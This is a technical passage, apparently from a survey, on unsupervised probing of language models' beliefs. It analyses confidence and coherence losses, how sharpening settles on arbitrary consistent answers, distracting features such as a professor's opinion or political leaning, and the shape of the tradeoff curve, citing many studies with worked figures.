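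A probe's confidence is also a poor guide to its accuracy. *Truth-value judgment in language models* (2024) points out that a linear probe's confidence depends only on the size of its weights. Doubling them all makes the outputs more extreme without changing which text in a pair gets the higher probability. *Comparing Optimization Targets for Contrast-Consistent Search* (Fry, Fallows and colleagues, 2023) gives an example from UnifiedQA, a model with an encoder that reads the question and a decoder that writes the answer. Probes on the encoder were much more confident than probes on the decoder, but they got 52.3% of the questions right, compared with 97.8% for the decoder probes. Fry and colleagues suggest not treating these outputs as probabilities.

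They also tried another objective, which rewards distance between the two activations in a pair and penalizes a midpoint far from zero. Average accuracy rose from 71.1% to 75.6%. However, they used labels to choose the weight between the two parts, so the result shows that a better balance existed, but not that it could be found without labels.

### How hard each term pushes

Confidence terms differ in how hard they push at different values of p. They are easiest to compare along the line q = 1 − p, where every answer is coherent and the coherence loss is zero. Training acts on z, the logit of p, so the table gives the push on z, which is how fast the penalty falls as z rises. The table covers p at or above 1/2. Below 1/2, the pushes are the same size but move p towards 0. For terms with a kink at 1/2, the first number is the push just above 1/2.

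| Confidence term | Penalty | Push at p = 0.5 | Push at p = 0.6 | Push at p = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squared minimum | min(p, 1 − p)² | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.02 |
| Entropy | −p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p) | 0 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Margin with m = 0.3 | max(0, 0.3 − \|p − 1/2\|) | 0.25 | 0.24 | 0 |
| Squared distance from the uniform answer | −2(p − 1/2)² | 0 | 0.10 | 0.14 |
| KL distance from the uniform answer | ln(4p(1 − p)) | 0 | 0.20 | 0.80 |

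The squared minimum pushes hardest on probabilities near 1/2, where the model has the least evidence. It pushes a 0.51 caused by noise harder than a well-founded 0.9. For a fair coin, 1/2 is the right answer, so the term pushes hardest when the model is close to being correct.

Researchers have long used an entropy penalty for training with few labels. Its gradient is −z·p(1 − p), which is zero at p = 1/2 because z is zero there. The all-halves answer is therefore an unstable equilibrium, since any small deviation grows. The gradient's magnitude peaks at p ≈ 0.82 and then falls.

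The margin term pushes p at a constant rate until p reaches the chosen margin, here 0.8 or 0.2, and then stops. It is the only term in the table that doesn't reward certainty over moderate confidence. But someone has to choose m, and a margin that suits easy questions will force overconfidence on hard ones.

The last two rows reward distance from the uniform answer. One version of the KL divergence gives twice the entropy penalty, apart from a constant. The other, shown in the table, rewards confidence without limit. Moving a probability from 0.99 to 0.999 lowers the penalty by 2.3, and moving it to 0.9999 lowers it by another 2.3. A squared coherence loss for a statement and its negation never exceeds 1, so this version of the KL term can easily dominate the objective.

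Scoville, Gao and colleagues (2024) trained probes this way in *A Little Confidence Goes a Long Way*. Their probe ends in a softmax, which forces p and q to add up to 1, so it doesn't need a coherence loss. Their confidence term is min(p, 1 − p) raised to the power 0.3, with a weight of 10. Its push on z is nearly constant, between about 1.2 and 1.4 at the three credences in the table. To keep the probabilities from collapsing to 0 and 1, they add a term that rewards entropy, with a weight of 1.

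By Scoville and colleagues' own formulas, the entropy term is too weak to keep p away from 0 and 1. At p = 0.9, it pulls z back with a force of about 0.2 against an outward push of about 1.4, and the total loss is lowest at p = 0 and p = 1. The probe's last layer is more likely to be what restrains p, since its limited range keeps p between 0.12 and 0.88 before a final rescaling. Scoville and colleagues also use confidence again after training, to pick from a set of probes the one whose answers lie furthest from 1/2 in total.

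### From one statement to many

Applying a confidence term to each credence and adding up the results can reward the wrong answers when there are many linked statements. Suppose that exactly one of ten horses will win a race, and each statement says that a particular horse wins. The uniform answer gives each statement a credence of 1/10. A better-informed model might rule out eight horses and give the other two 1/2 each. Under the squared minimum, the uniform answer gets a penalty of 10 × 0.01 = 0.1 and the informed answer gets 2 × 0.25 = 0.5. A margin term with m = 0.3 doesn't penalize the uniform answer at all, since 1/10 is already far enough from 1/2.

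Starting from the uniform answer, the squared minimum also pushes in the wrong direction. It lowers all ten credences towards 0, although one of the horses must win. The coherence loss then has to undo part of the confidence term's effect.

How much a confidence term matters depends on how the developer words the statements. In *Unsupervised Contrast-Consistent Ranking with Language Models*, Stoehr, Cheng and colleagues (2023) extended contrast-consistent search to rankings, such as countries by size. In one version, the probe gives each item a score for "ranks first or lower", "ranks second or lower" and so on. With four items, the scores in these columns must add up to 4, 3, 2 and 1. Giving every item the same scores of 1, 3/4, 1/2 and 1/4 meets this requirement without ranking them, so they add min(s, 1 − s) to the loss for each score s.

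On these statements, the sum falls as answers become more informative, as it should. It is 4 for the uniform answer, 2 for an answer that specifies only which two items belong in the top half, and 0 for a definite ranking. If the statements were instead "ranks exactly first", "ranks exactly second" and so on, the sum would be 4 for both the uniform answer and the one that specifies only the top half.

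Stoehr and colleagues also tested a margin term, which gives each item a single score and penalizes any two scores that differ by less than m. For a statement and its negation, this is the margin term from the table with a different scale. Their best results came from a third version, which compares items three at a time and also uses a margin. They did not tune the margins. Across six datasets, their probes ranked items better than prompting did for two small models, DeBERTa and GPT-2, and at least as well for the larger MPT-7B.

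Hess and Levine looked for terms that would work for any set of statements. Their main proposal has three steps:

1. Replace the model's credences with the nearest coherent ones.
2. Among all the distributions over worlds that give those coherent credences, find the one with the highest entropy.
3. Add that entropy to the loss.

In the horse race, this penalty is 3.32 bits for the uniform answer, 1 bit for the two-horse answer and 0 for certainty. Rewording a statement adds no worlds, so coherent answers to the reworded versions don't change the penalty. The correction in step 1 also prevents a model from being rewarded for confident contradictions. It changes credences of 0.9 in both a statement and its negation to 1/2 each, which gives the full penalty of 1 bit. The symmetric minimum that Schouten and Bloem used gives the same pair a penalty of only 0.01.

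Hess and Levine suggest two variations. One replaces the logarithm in the entropy with another proper scoring rule. With the Brier score, the penalty for a statement and its negation becomes p(1 − p), which has the same shape as the squared distance from the uniform answer. The other variation rewards that distance directly, for any number of statements, but this favors certainty in some worlds over others. In the example of rain and heavy rain, the uniform answer is 1/3 for heavy rain and 2/3 for rain. The squared distance from it is 0.56 for certainty in heavy rain or in no rain, but only 0.22 for certainty in light rain. A model with no evidence about the weather would therefore get a smaller reward for certainty in light rain than for certainty in either alternative. Entropy does not have this bias, because it is zero for certainty in any world.

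Hess and Levine did not train a model with any of these terms, or with their fourth option, which relies on noise in a KL loss to encourage confidence. Their only experiment merges two forecasts of a missing letter in a word and needs no confidence term.

However, there is evidence about a close relative of their main proposal. In *Neuro-Symbolic Entropy Regularization*, Ahmed, Wang and colleagues (2022) treat a network's outputs as independent coin flips, discard every combination that breaks the logical rule, rescale the remaining probabilities to total 1, and penalize the entropy of the resulting distribution. No other distribution that obeys the rule and gives the same credences has higher entropy, so the two penalties differ only in how they repair incoherent answers. For credences of 0.9 in a statement and 0.3 in its negation, the nearest coherent pair by squared distance is 0.8 and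 0.2. Discarding the impossible combinations gives about 0.95 and 0.05, and therefore a smaller penalty.

Ahmed and colleagues compared this restricted entropy with the entropy of all combinations, including impossible ones. They expected the latter to push networks towards confident but invalid answers. They added each to semantic loss in networks that also had labels. The tasks were Xu and colleagues' grid paths and sushi rankings, plus finding the minimum-weight route across maps from the video game Warcraft II. Each table cell gives the share of fully correct outputs, then the share of valid ones.

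| Task | Semantic loss alone | With entropy of all combinations | With entropy of valid combinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid paths | 28.5%, 69.9% | 29.0%, 75.2% | 30.1%, 91.6% |
| Sushi rankings | 15.0%, 69.8% | 17.5%, 80.2% | 18.2%, 96.0% |
| Warcraft routes | 50.9%, 67.4% | 51.5%, 67.7% | 55.0%, 69.8% |

The restricted entropy did best on every measure, but on the first two tasks it increased the share of valid outputs much more than the share of correct ones. Valid but wrong paths on the grid rose from 41.4% of all outputs to 61.5%, and valid but wrong sushi rankings rose from 54.8% to 77.8%. On the Warcraft maps, valid but wrong outputs fell slightly, from 16.5% to 14.8%. The Warcraft network was already right about half the time, so more of the added confidence may have gone to correct answers.

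Computing time is a further obstacle for any term that measures entropy over worlds. The entropy of the uniform distribution is the logarithm of the number of worlds, so calculating it requires counting the assignments that satisfy the rules, a problem with no known efficient general solution. Ahmed and colleagues compile the rules into a logical circuit, then calculate the entropy in time proportional to the circuit's size. For some sets of rules, though, the circuit grows exponentially.

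## Why sharpening settles on an arbitrary consistent set of answers

Once a coherence loss has a confidence term, the uniform answer no longer has the lowest loss. Training then becomes *sharpening*, which moves probability towards the answers the model already favours. Every consistent set of answers has the same lowest loss, so the one the model reaches depends on its starting point and the patterns it can most easily use.

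### Every world ties for the lowest loss

Suppose the confidence term is the entropy of the distribution over worlds. Entropy is *concave*, meaning that a blend of two distributions has at least as much entropy as the two have on average. Certainty of heads and certainty of tails both have zero entropy, for instance, while an even blend of them has 1 bit. The rest follows in four steps:

1. Every coherent set of credences comes from some distribution over worlds. That distribution is a blend of corners, where a corner puts all the weight on one world.
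2. Every corner has zero entropy. Any true blend has more, because a world with a weight w between 0 and 1 adds −w log₂ w, which is positive.
3. Training has no stable resting place between the corners. A blend has more entropy than the average of two points equally far from it on opposite sides, so entropy falls in at least one of the two directions.
4. Every corner is coherent, so its coherence loss is zero too. The total, coherence loss plus λ times entropy, is therefore zero at every world and positive everywhere else.

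If n statements are logically independent, there are 2ⁿ consistent ways to label them true or false. Twenty such statements give 1,048,576 sets of answers that the objective scores equally, and only one of them is correct. Raising the confidence weight λ doesn't break the tie, because the term it multiplies is zero for every set. Other confidence terms have the same problem. For example, the squared minimum from contrast-consistent search isn't concave, but it also scores the two certain answers to a question equally.

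An example with three linked statements shows that a small change can alter the outcome. The statements are "Ann is taller than Ben", "Ben is taller than Cara" and "Ann is taller than Cara". Of the eight combinations of true and false, two are impossible because they make the heights run in a circle. The other six correspond to the six possible orders. Suppose a model gives a weight of 0.16 to each of three orders and divides the remaining 0.52 among the other three, which the table shows with the tallest person first.

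| Ann, Ben, Cara | Ann, Cara, Ben | Cara, Ben, Ann | Credences at the start | Credences after sharpening |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.17 | 0.18 | 0.17 | 0.51, 0.49, 0.51 | 1, 0, 1 |
| 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.19 | 0.49, 0.49, 0.49 | 0, 0, 0 |
| 0.19 | 0.16 | 0.17 | 0.51, 0.51, 0.51 | 1, 1, 1 |

If the model has a separate output for each order, gradient descent on the entropy widens the lead of whichever order starts ahead, until that order has all the weight. The first two rows differ by a shift of 0.02, but the model ends up certain that Ann is the tallest in one and the shortest in the other. Its credences are coherent throughout. If the initial lead is noise, the model has a one in six chance of ending at the true order.

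### Any feature of the questions can reach the lowest loss

Real networks compute their answers from features of the text rather than keeping a separate number for every world, so in practice we need to know which features can produce a confident and coherent set of answers. In *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues prove two theorems about this for contrast-consistent search.

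The first theorem is that a probe can reach the lowest possible loss by tracking any yes-no feature of the questions, even an irrelevant one. For example, a probe could track whether the question has an even number of letters, giving 1 to the "Yes" text and 0 to the "No" text if it does, and the reverse if it doesn't. The two probabilities always add up to 1, so the coherence loss is zero. One of them is always 0, so the confidence term is zero as well.

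The second theorem covers probes that are neither certain nor fully coherent. It states that any probe can be turned into one that gives any chosen set of answers at the same loss. Wherever the probe's answer differs from the chosen one, the construction replaces both of its probabilities with 1 minus their value. For example, (0.8, 0.3) becomes (0.2, 0.7). The pairs add up to 1.1 and 0.9, each 0.1 away from 1, so the squared error is 0.01 for both. The proof uses the symmetric confidence term, which treats 0 and 1 alike and is 0.04 for both pairs. But the probe's overall probability of "Yes", the average of p and 1 − q, changes from 0.75 to 0.25. Since neither term changes, the two probes have the same loss however the terms are weighted.

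Sharpening can settle on a set of answers in which every correct answer is reversed, so researchers still use labels to decide which end of a probe's scale means "true". *OpenHalDet* (2026), a benchmark for detecting false or unsupported model outputs, trains such probes without labels and then uses labels to decide whether to reverse their scores.

The theorems do not establish whether such a probe can be linear, or whether training would find it. A linear probe is often possible because, as Schouten and Bloem note, a small dataset can easily contain fewer texts than each activation has numbers. A linear probe can then usually fit any labelling of the training texts, and which labelling it learns depends on the optimization procedure.

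### Training tends to find the most prominent feature

Laurito, Maiya and colleagues (2024), in *Cluster-Norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge*, explain why the search favours prominent features. Pick a direction in the activations, and let X and Y be the positions of the "Yes" and "No" texts along it, each with an average of zero. The variance of the difference between them is

E(X²) + E(Y²) − 2E(XY)

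where E is the average over all questions. The first two terms are large when the positions lie far from zero, which gives confident probabilities. The last term adds to the variance when X and Y have opposite signs, which gives coherent ones. A direction along which the two texts differ widely therefore tends to have a low loss, whatever it represents.

Farquhar and colleagues tested this on film reviews. They added "Banana" to the end of a random half of the prompts and "Shed" to the end of the rest. They trained probes from 50 random starting points on the activations of Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters. The probes were good at telling positive reviews from negative ones without the added words, but their accuracy fell to chance when the words were included. Many of the probes instead sorted the reviews by the added word with 100% accuracy. Two simpler methods that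 look only for the widest separation in the activations, with 50 runs each, also sorted by the added word.

A probe that read only the last word could not produce this result, because both texts in a pair end with the same word and would get equal probabilities. Laurito and colleagues suggest that the model also represents combinations, such as "positive" appearing together with "Banana". The difference between the two texts then depends on the last word. Before training, the method subtracts the average activation, which leaves a remainder that points one way for "Banana" and the opposite way for "Shed". A probe can use that remainder to give confident and coherent answers.

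In a less artificial test, Farquhar and colleagues introduced Alice, an expert whose answers everybody copies, and randomly added either "Alice thinks it is positive" or "Alice thinks it is negative". The probes learned Alice's stated opinion instead of the sentiment of the review. T5-FLAN-XXL, a model trained to follow instructions, showed the effect clearly only when the prompt repeated Alice's opinion several times. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that the probes may have detected only whether the word in Alice's opinion matched the word in the proposed answer, rather than what Alice believed.

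Evidence for a subtler version is mixed. Its prompt described Alice as an anti-capitalist who gives wrong answers about companies, but did not state an opinion on the question being asked. Almost half of the contrast-consistent probes on Chinchilla then gave Alice's wrong answers about companies, while remaining fairly accurate on other topics. The simpler methods stayed accurate on both companies and other topics. Laurito and colleagues could not reproduce the effect on three other models.

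As a remedy, they proposed grouping similar pairs of texts and subtracting the average activation within each group instead of over the whole dataset. In the random-word test on the model Mistral-7B, this raised the average accuracy of contrast-consistent probes from 53% to 77%. A probe trained with labels reached 94%.

### Political leaning, toxicity and a professor's opinion

Few real datasets contain anything like "Banana" and "Shed", but many contain features that could be more prominent than truth. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, tested several such features on Llama 3.1 8B. They compared contrast-consistent search with other probes, prompting methods, and probes trained on labels from an easier task. When a probe had no labels to show which end of its scale meant "true", they chose the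 end that scored better, so their results for these probes, if anything, overstate performance.

In one set of tests, the model had to pick the correct one of two solutions to a school maths problem. Canavan and colleagues added a distraction that favoured one of the solutions at random:

- **A professor's opinion.** The prompt included "a professor said the answer is", followed by the answer from one of the solutions. Most methods lost more than 10 percentage points of accuracy.
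- **Punctuation.** One solution had extra exclamation marks, question marks and full stops. Most methods stayed within 5 points of their original accuracy.
- **Tense.** One solution was in the past or future tense instead of the present. Most methods stayed within 2 points.

The pattern fits the idea that prominence matters, although Canavan and colleagues inferred each feature's prominence from the size of its effect and did not measure it separately. The remedy proposed by Laurito and colleagues did not help appreciably when the distraction was the professor's opinion.

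Another test used LIAR, a collection of political statements whose labels for factual correctness and political leaning are uncorrelated. When the prompt was about political leaning, every method's answers matched the leaning labels better than the correctness labels. When the prompt was about factual correctness, the answers still matched the leaning labels better, except for methods that combined many high-variance directions. Similarly, when the prompt was about sexual explicitness in comments from news sites, all but one of the unsupervised and easy-to-hard methods gave answers that matched toxicity at least about as well as explicitness. The exception was a method that repeatedly feeds the model its own answers as examples.

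These failures would be hard to notice. Someone who trained a probe without labels to detect false political statements would get confident, coherent answers, and would need labels to discover that the probe was detecting left-wing statements instead.

Sharpening can also produce confidence where no answer is correct. Canavan and colleagues mixed maths solutions with political value judgements, such as how the law should treat the right to bear arms, and ran the methods on the larger Llama 3.1 70B. Ideally, the scores would be extreme for the maths and intermediate for the value judgements. They measured the share of the total variation in scores that came from the maths, which would be 50% if the two kinds of claim had identical scores. No method reached 60% without labels for the task.

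### What more constraints can settle

Additional logical checks can't reduce the number of worlds, because a check is valid only if every world passes it, but they can settle which end of the scale means "true". The checks in the height example can't distinguish a set of answers from its opposite, because reversing all three answers reverses the order of the three people, which is still a possible order.

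Adding a conjunction, as Burns and colleagues suggested, can rule out reversed answers. If only A is true, reversing the answers to A, B and "A and B" would make "A and B" true but A false, which is impossible. The method works only if the model can represent conjunctions correctly. Even then, all four combinations of truth values for A and B still score equally well.

More checks can also exclude crude features. If the texts for A and B end with "Banana" and the text for "A and B" ends with "Shed", a probe that goes by the last word may accept both statements and reject their conjunction. Farquhar and colleagues expect that stronger checks could remove such trivial distractions, but not features that represent what somebody else believes. If a person's opinions are consistent, they could all be true together, so they pass every logical check.

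Constraints can rule out more interpretations when they contain facts about the case at hand. *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (Takemura, Inoue and Nishino, 2026) studies when such constraints leave only one interpretation. In its first example, four symbols each stand for a different digit from 0 to 3. The first and fourth symbols add up to 3, and so do the second and third. The intended reading is (0, 1, 2, 3), but seven others also fit, including (0, 2, 1, 3) and (3, 1, 2, 0). A network could satisfy both sums while misreading every digit.

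Takemura and colleagues prove that a valid reading is unique only if swapping any two of its values breaks some constraint. This condition is necessary but not sufficient. Suppose three symbols stand for 0, 1 and 2, and each symbol is one more than the symbol before it, with 0 following 2. Any swap breaks this pattern, yet (0, 1, 2), (1, 2, 0) and (2, 0, 1) all fit it. They leave open which conditions would be sufficient in general.

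Checking whether a particular set of constraints is unambiguous is also hard in the worst case. A second valid reading proves that the constraints are ambiguous, and a computer can verify one quickly, but proving that they are unambiguous requires ruling out every alternative. Takemura and colleagues show that this problem is *coNP-complete*, which makes it as hard as proving that a logical formula can never be true. No known algorithm does that efficiently for every formula.

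Practical cases can be easier. On eight benchmark tasks with up to 21 network outputs, the search took about half a second or less, although it stopped after finding 10,000 alternatives. When every output had to have a different value, the constraints fixed a single reading in two of the eight tasks. In two tasks about driving scenes, the search reached its limit of 10,000. The constraints for the driving tasks and two others came from only two to eight artificial examples, so a full training set might exclude more readings.

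Labels can resolve the remaining ambiguity. If each label can take r values, singling out one of M readings needs at least log M / log r labels. For the eight readings of the four symbols, this minimum is 1.5, and two well-chosen labels are enough. For n independent yes-no statements, there are 2ⁿ worlds, so the same formula gives n labels. Coherence then saves no labels unless something else narrows down the candidates.

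### Why training may find the truth anyway

The model's representations might narrow down the consistent sets of answers. Burns has argued that few features in a language model behave like consistent beliefs, so researchers could list them and pick out the one that represents what the model knows. If there were 1,000 such features, ten labels could in principle be enough, provided each label halved the number of candidates. Farquhar and colleagues doubt that the list would be short, because a model that predicts internet text benefits from representing the beliefs of many political groups, cultures and famous people. People would also have to know the answers to questions on which those beliefs differ from the truth, so that they could label them.

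A stronger defence is that truth is often the most prominent feature of the pairs. Burns and colleagues found that probes could sometimes do well after training on a single pair, although results varied widely between datasets. Probes also worked on tasks they had not been trained on. Those trained on Amazon reviews averaged 71.8% across the datasets, slightly more than probes trained and tested on the same dataset. A probe that had learned a quirk of one dataset would be unlikely to transfer so well.

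Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) suggest why models might represent truth this way in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*. True statements tend to appear with other true statements, and likewise for false ones, so tracking whether a text has been accurate so far helps a model predict what comes next. The researchers trained a small one-layer model on data with this pattern. It first memorized individual facts and later learned to separate true statements from false ones along a direction in its activations. Experiments on pretrained language models supported the explanation.

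How reliably a probe finds that direction depends on the dataset. Schouten and Bloem trained probes from 30 random starting points on each of nine datasets. On statements about which country a city is in, accuracy was 99% and barely varied. On SNLI, which tests whether one sentence follows from another, accuracy averaged 71% with a standard deviation of 14 points when the probes used the activations at the answer word. They found that probes were unreliable on the datasets whose paired texts did not differ in one clear feature.

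Truth is also less prominent for some kinds of question. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (Poulis, Crovella and Terzi, 2026) reports results from probes trained with labels, mainly on Llama 3.1 8B. For simple facts about cities, the probes separated true from false almost perfectly from the early or middle layers onwards. For arithmetic and for counting the cities in a list, the separation appeared only in later layers, and probes transferred less well as the number of steps increased. The choice of layer mattered even for simple facts. In layers 4 to 10, a probe trained on statements such as "The city of Paris is in France" systematically classified true negated statements as false and false ones as true.

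These probes were trained with labels, so the results show where a truth direction exists, but a probe trained without labels might still settle on something else. The weaker results on multi-step questions are a particular problem for the defence, because the questions developers lack labels for often take many steps to answer.

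## The shape of the tradeoff curve

Whether raising the confidence weight λ makes the model more confident and less coherent depends on which answers it can give. Each set of answers it could give is a point on a plot with the coherence loss C on the horizontal axis and the confidence loss F (the value of the confidence term) on the vertical axis. Lower is better on both. One point *dominates* another if it is at least as low on both axes and lower on at least one. The *Pareto frontier*, or tradeoff curve, consists of the achievable points that no other achievable point dominates.

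If a model can give any combination of answers, the frontier is a single point. Being certain that any one world is the actual one gives C = 0 and F = 0, which dominates every other point. There is then no tradeoff between coherence and confidence, and changing λ affects only the path that training takes.

The same thing happens when developers train one network on several tasks. *Revisiting Scalarization in Multi-Task Learning* (Hu, Xian and colleagues, 2023) studied linear networks in which all tasks share a layer. If that layer has at least as many units as there are tasks, the network can reach its best loss on every task at once, and any weighting of the task losses leads to that result. With fewer units, the tasks compete and a tradeoff curve appears. In a practical example, *Harmony Harness* (2026) used an automated search to find better software for running AI agents, scoring candidates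 on two objectives. On one benchmark, two candidates were on the frontier in early rounds, but by the last round a single candidate was best on both objectives.

Coherence and confidence therefore trade off only if the objective includes a third aim, such as accuracy, or the model is too limited to be both certain and coherent.

### A probe that cannot tell a statement from its negation

Suppose that a probe finds no usable difference between the two texts in a contrast pair, so it must give both the same probability, p = q. With the squared minimum as the confidence term, the losses are C = (2p − 1)² and F = p². The best answer follows in three steps:

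1. The total loss is (2p − 1)² + λp².
2. Its slope is 4(2p − 1) + 2λp, which is zero at p = 2/(4 + λ).
3. At that point C = λ²/(4 + λ)² and F = 4/(4 + λ)², so the total is λ/(4 + λ).

At λ = 1, the best uninformed answer under contrast-consistent search is p = 0.4, with a loss of 0.2. *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* notes that 0.6 does equally well with the symmetric confidence term. The formula for the best uninformed loss, λ/(4 + λ), is also a useful baseline, because if a trained probe's loss is no lower, there is no evidence that the probe distinguishes statements from their negations.

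For p between 0 and 1/2, √C = 1 − 2p and √F = p, so the curve is

√C + 2√F = 1

Probabilities above 1/2 raise both losses, so they are not on the frontier. The curve starts at C = 0, F = 0.25, where the probe answers 1/2, and ends at C = 1, F = 0, where it denies every statement and every negation. The curve is *convex*, meaning that it lies below the straight line between any two of its points. Lowering the probability reduces F most and raises C least near 1/2. Moving from 0.5 to 0.4 lowers F by 0.09 and raises C by 0.04, while moving from 0.1 to 0 lowers F by 0.01 and raises C by 0.36.

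Points with the same total C + λF form a straight line with slope −1/λ. Minimizing the total means sliding this line towards the origin, and λ selects the point where the line last touches the curve. On this curve the slope changes smoothly from vertical at p = 1/2 to flat at p = 0. Every point between the ends therefore has its own weight, λ = 2/p − 4.

### With entropy, the answer jumps

Now replace p² with the entropy H(p) = −p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p). The probe and its possible answers are the same, but the curve has a different shape. Writing the entropy in terms of the coherence loss gives

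H = ln 2 − C/2 − C²/12 − C³/30 − …

Every term after the first is negative, so the curve falls more steeply as C grows. It is *concave*, bulging above the straight line between its ends, so a line sliding towards the origin last touches it at one of those ends. Answering 1/2 has a loss of λ ln 2 and answering 0 has a loss of 1, which are equal at λ = 1/ln 2, or about 1.44. The best answer is 1/2 below that weight and either 0 or 1, which are equally good, above it.

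| p | C | F = p² | λ that selects p, squared minimum | H(p) | λ that selects p, entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.693 | Any below 1.44 |
| 0.4 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 1 | 0.673 | None |
| 0.3 | 0.16 | 0.09 | 2.67 | 0.611 | None |
| 0.2 | 0.36 | 0.04 | 6 | 0.500 | None |
| 0.1 | 0.64 | 0.01 | 16 | 0.325 | None |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | No finite weight | 0 | Any above 1.44 |

In practice, the jump may not happen at 1.44, because gradient descent finds a nearby minimum, which may not be the lowest one. The answer 1/2 remains a local minimum until λ reaches 2, and 0 is a local minimum for every positive λ. At λ = 1.8, for example, certainty has the lower loss, but a probe that starts between about 0.24 and 0.76 goes to 1/2. At λ = 1, 1/2 has the lower loss, but a probe that starts below 0.02 goes to 0.

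The shape of the curve depends on how the objective measures each loss. If the losses are left unsquared, as |p + q − 1| and min(p, q), the curve is a straight line. All its points are then equally good at λ = 2, and for any other λ the best point is at one end. Squaring the entropy, by contrast, makes its curve convex. The best answer then stays at 1/2 until λ reaches 1.44 and moves gradually after that, though it is still sensitive to λ and falls to 0.1 by λ = 2.24.

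### Weighted sums miss concave stretches

For any pair of losses, a weighted sum can select only points that a straight line can touch from below, so it misses any stretch where the frontier bulges outwards. Engineers have known of this limitation for decades, and *A Closer Look at Drawbacks of Minimizing Weighted Sums of Objectives* (Das and Dennis, 1997) examines it in detail.

Missing such a point is not always a disadvantage. Training averages the loss over many questions, and a probe with p = q can still answer some questions differently from others. If it answers 1/2 on 64% of the questions and 0 on the other 36%, its average coherence loss is 0.36 and its average entropy is 0.444. Answering 0.2 on every question gives the same coherence loss but an entropy of 0.500. The mixture therefore scores better on the objective, although the 36% of questions it answers with certainty can be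 chosen arbitrarily. When such mixing is allowed, the frontier becomes the straight line between its two ends, and every mixture has the same objective value at λ = 1.44.

*Caveats for information bottleneck in deterministic scenarios* (Kolchinsky, Tracey and Van Kuyk, 2018) found a similar straight line in another field. The *information bottleneck* is a method for compressing an input into a summary that still predicts a label. It maximizes the information the summary gives about the label, minus β times the information the summary keeps about the input. If each input has one correct label, an ideal summary keeps one bit about the input for every bit it gives about the label, until it reveals the label completely. After that, keeping more about the input adds no information about the label. The frontier is therefore a sloping straight line followed by a flat one.

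For every β between 0 and 1, the best solution is the corner where the two lines meet, and the summary there is the label. A researcher who varies β to get different degrees of compression will therefore keep getting the same one. At β = 1, all points on the slope score equally, including trivial solutions such as copying the label with some probability and otherwise outputting 0. Kolchinsky and colleagues propose squaring the compression term, so that each point on the slope is the best solution for a different β. They also show that the problem is nearly the same when the labels are slightly noisy.

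In the multi-task case, the missing points can be the ones developers most want. Hu and colleagues plotted the achievable results for three tasks that share a single unit, and the results formed several curved surfaces. The point that balances the three tasks lies in a valley where the surfaces meet. It is on the frontier, but no weighting of the tasks reaches it. They show that, with one shared unit, the whole frontier lies on a single surface only if the signs of some of the tasks' best predictions can be reversed so that no two are negatively related. As a remedy, they suggest randomizing between solutions, much like the mixture above.

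### Are the frontiers of language models convex?

If all the losses are convex functions of a model's parameters, sweeping the loss weights reaches the whole frontier, as *Do Current Multi-Task Optimization Methods in Deep Learning Even Help?* (2022) explains. Neural networks don't meet this condition. *Learning to Optimize Multi-Objective Alignment Through Dynamic Reward Weighting* (2025) argues that weighted sums are especially limited in online reinforcement learning, where a language model learns from rewards for its own outputs, because the objectives are highly non-convex functions of the model's parameters.

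That argument is incomplete, because the shape of the frontier depends on which outcomes are achievable, not on how parameters produce them. *SURF* (Jiang, Huang and Chen, 2026) proves that weighted sums reach every point on the frontier if the problem becomes strongly convex in some equivalent description. Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty for moving away from a reference model can meet this condition when described by how often the model takes each action in each situation. However, the proof assumes that the model can adopt any policy and that rewards depend only on the situation and the action. The guarantee does not cover the objectives considered here, because an entropy penalty depends on the model's own probabilities and is concave.

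Even on a convex frontier, evenly spaced weights can give unevenly spaced results. In the p = q example with the squared minimum, λ has to rise by 1 to move the answer from 0.5 to 0.4, but by 10 to move it from 0.2 to 0.1. Jiang and colleagues solve the problem for a few weights, measure the distance along the frontier between the results, and choose new weights that even out the gaps.

The *Tchebycheff* method minimizes the largest of the weighted losses instead of their sum, and it can reach concave stretches of the curve. In the entropy example, the larger of C and 0.72H is lowest at p = 0.2 and p = 0.8, which no weighted sum selects. Another alternative is to minimize one loss while capping the other with a constraint.

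Results with these methods have been mixed. In *Limitations of Scalarisation in MORL* (2025), which used 11 weight settings, reinforcement learning with weighted sums failed to find the non-convex part of a known frontier. The Tchebycheff method found several of the missing solutions but not all, and both methods lost some solutions they had found earlier in training. *Preference Conditioned Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tests a smooth approximation to the maximum in PPO, a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm. At small settings of its smoothing parameter, the formula became almost linear and lost its intended advantage.

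### What researchers have measured

There appears to be no published plot of coherence against confidence for a language model trained at a range of coherence weights. *Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (Dragonevskiy, 2026) comes closest, with an experiment that varied the weight on coherence. The coherence loss was the profit that a bettor could guarantee by betting against the model's credences. For a statement and its negation, this is |p + q − 1|/2. For one question asked in two formats, it is half the difference between the two credences. Both have a maximum of 0.5.

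Dragonevskiy fine-tuned Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small open-weight model, on facts with known answers and added the coherence loss with weight κ. Some runs also had an anchor, a Brier penalty on statements whose truth was known. The table gives averages over runs. "Chained questions" require combining several comparisons.

| κ | Anchor | Negation conflict | Format conflict | Facts right | Chained questions right |
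|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No | 0.282 | 0.116 | 83.2% | 94.0% |
| 0.3 | Yes | 0.0015 | 0.041 | 84.8% | 91.4% |
| 1 | Yes | 0.0003 | 0.058 | 85.0% | 95.1% |
| 1 | No | 0.003 | 0.043 | 78.9% | 70.4% |

With the anchor, greater coherence did not clearly reduce accuracy. The last row comes from an earlier four-run experiment that, unlike the others, did not select the best checkpoint, so the comparison is imperfect. One of its runs matched the accuracy of training without the coherence loss, while two fell to chance on the chained questions. A curve drawn through averages would therefore suggest a smooth decline that individual runs did not follow. Dragonevskiy found two kinds of collapse, one in which every credence was 1/2 and another in which credences were extreme and consistent but unrelated to the truth.

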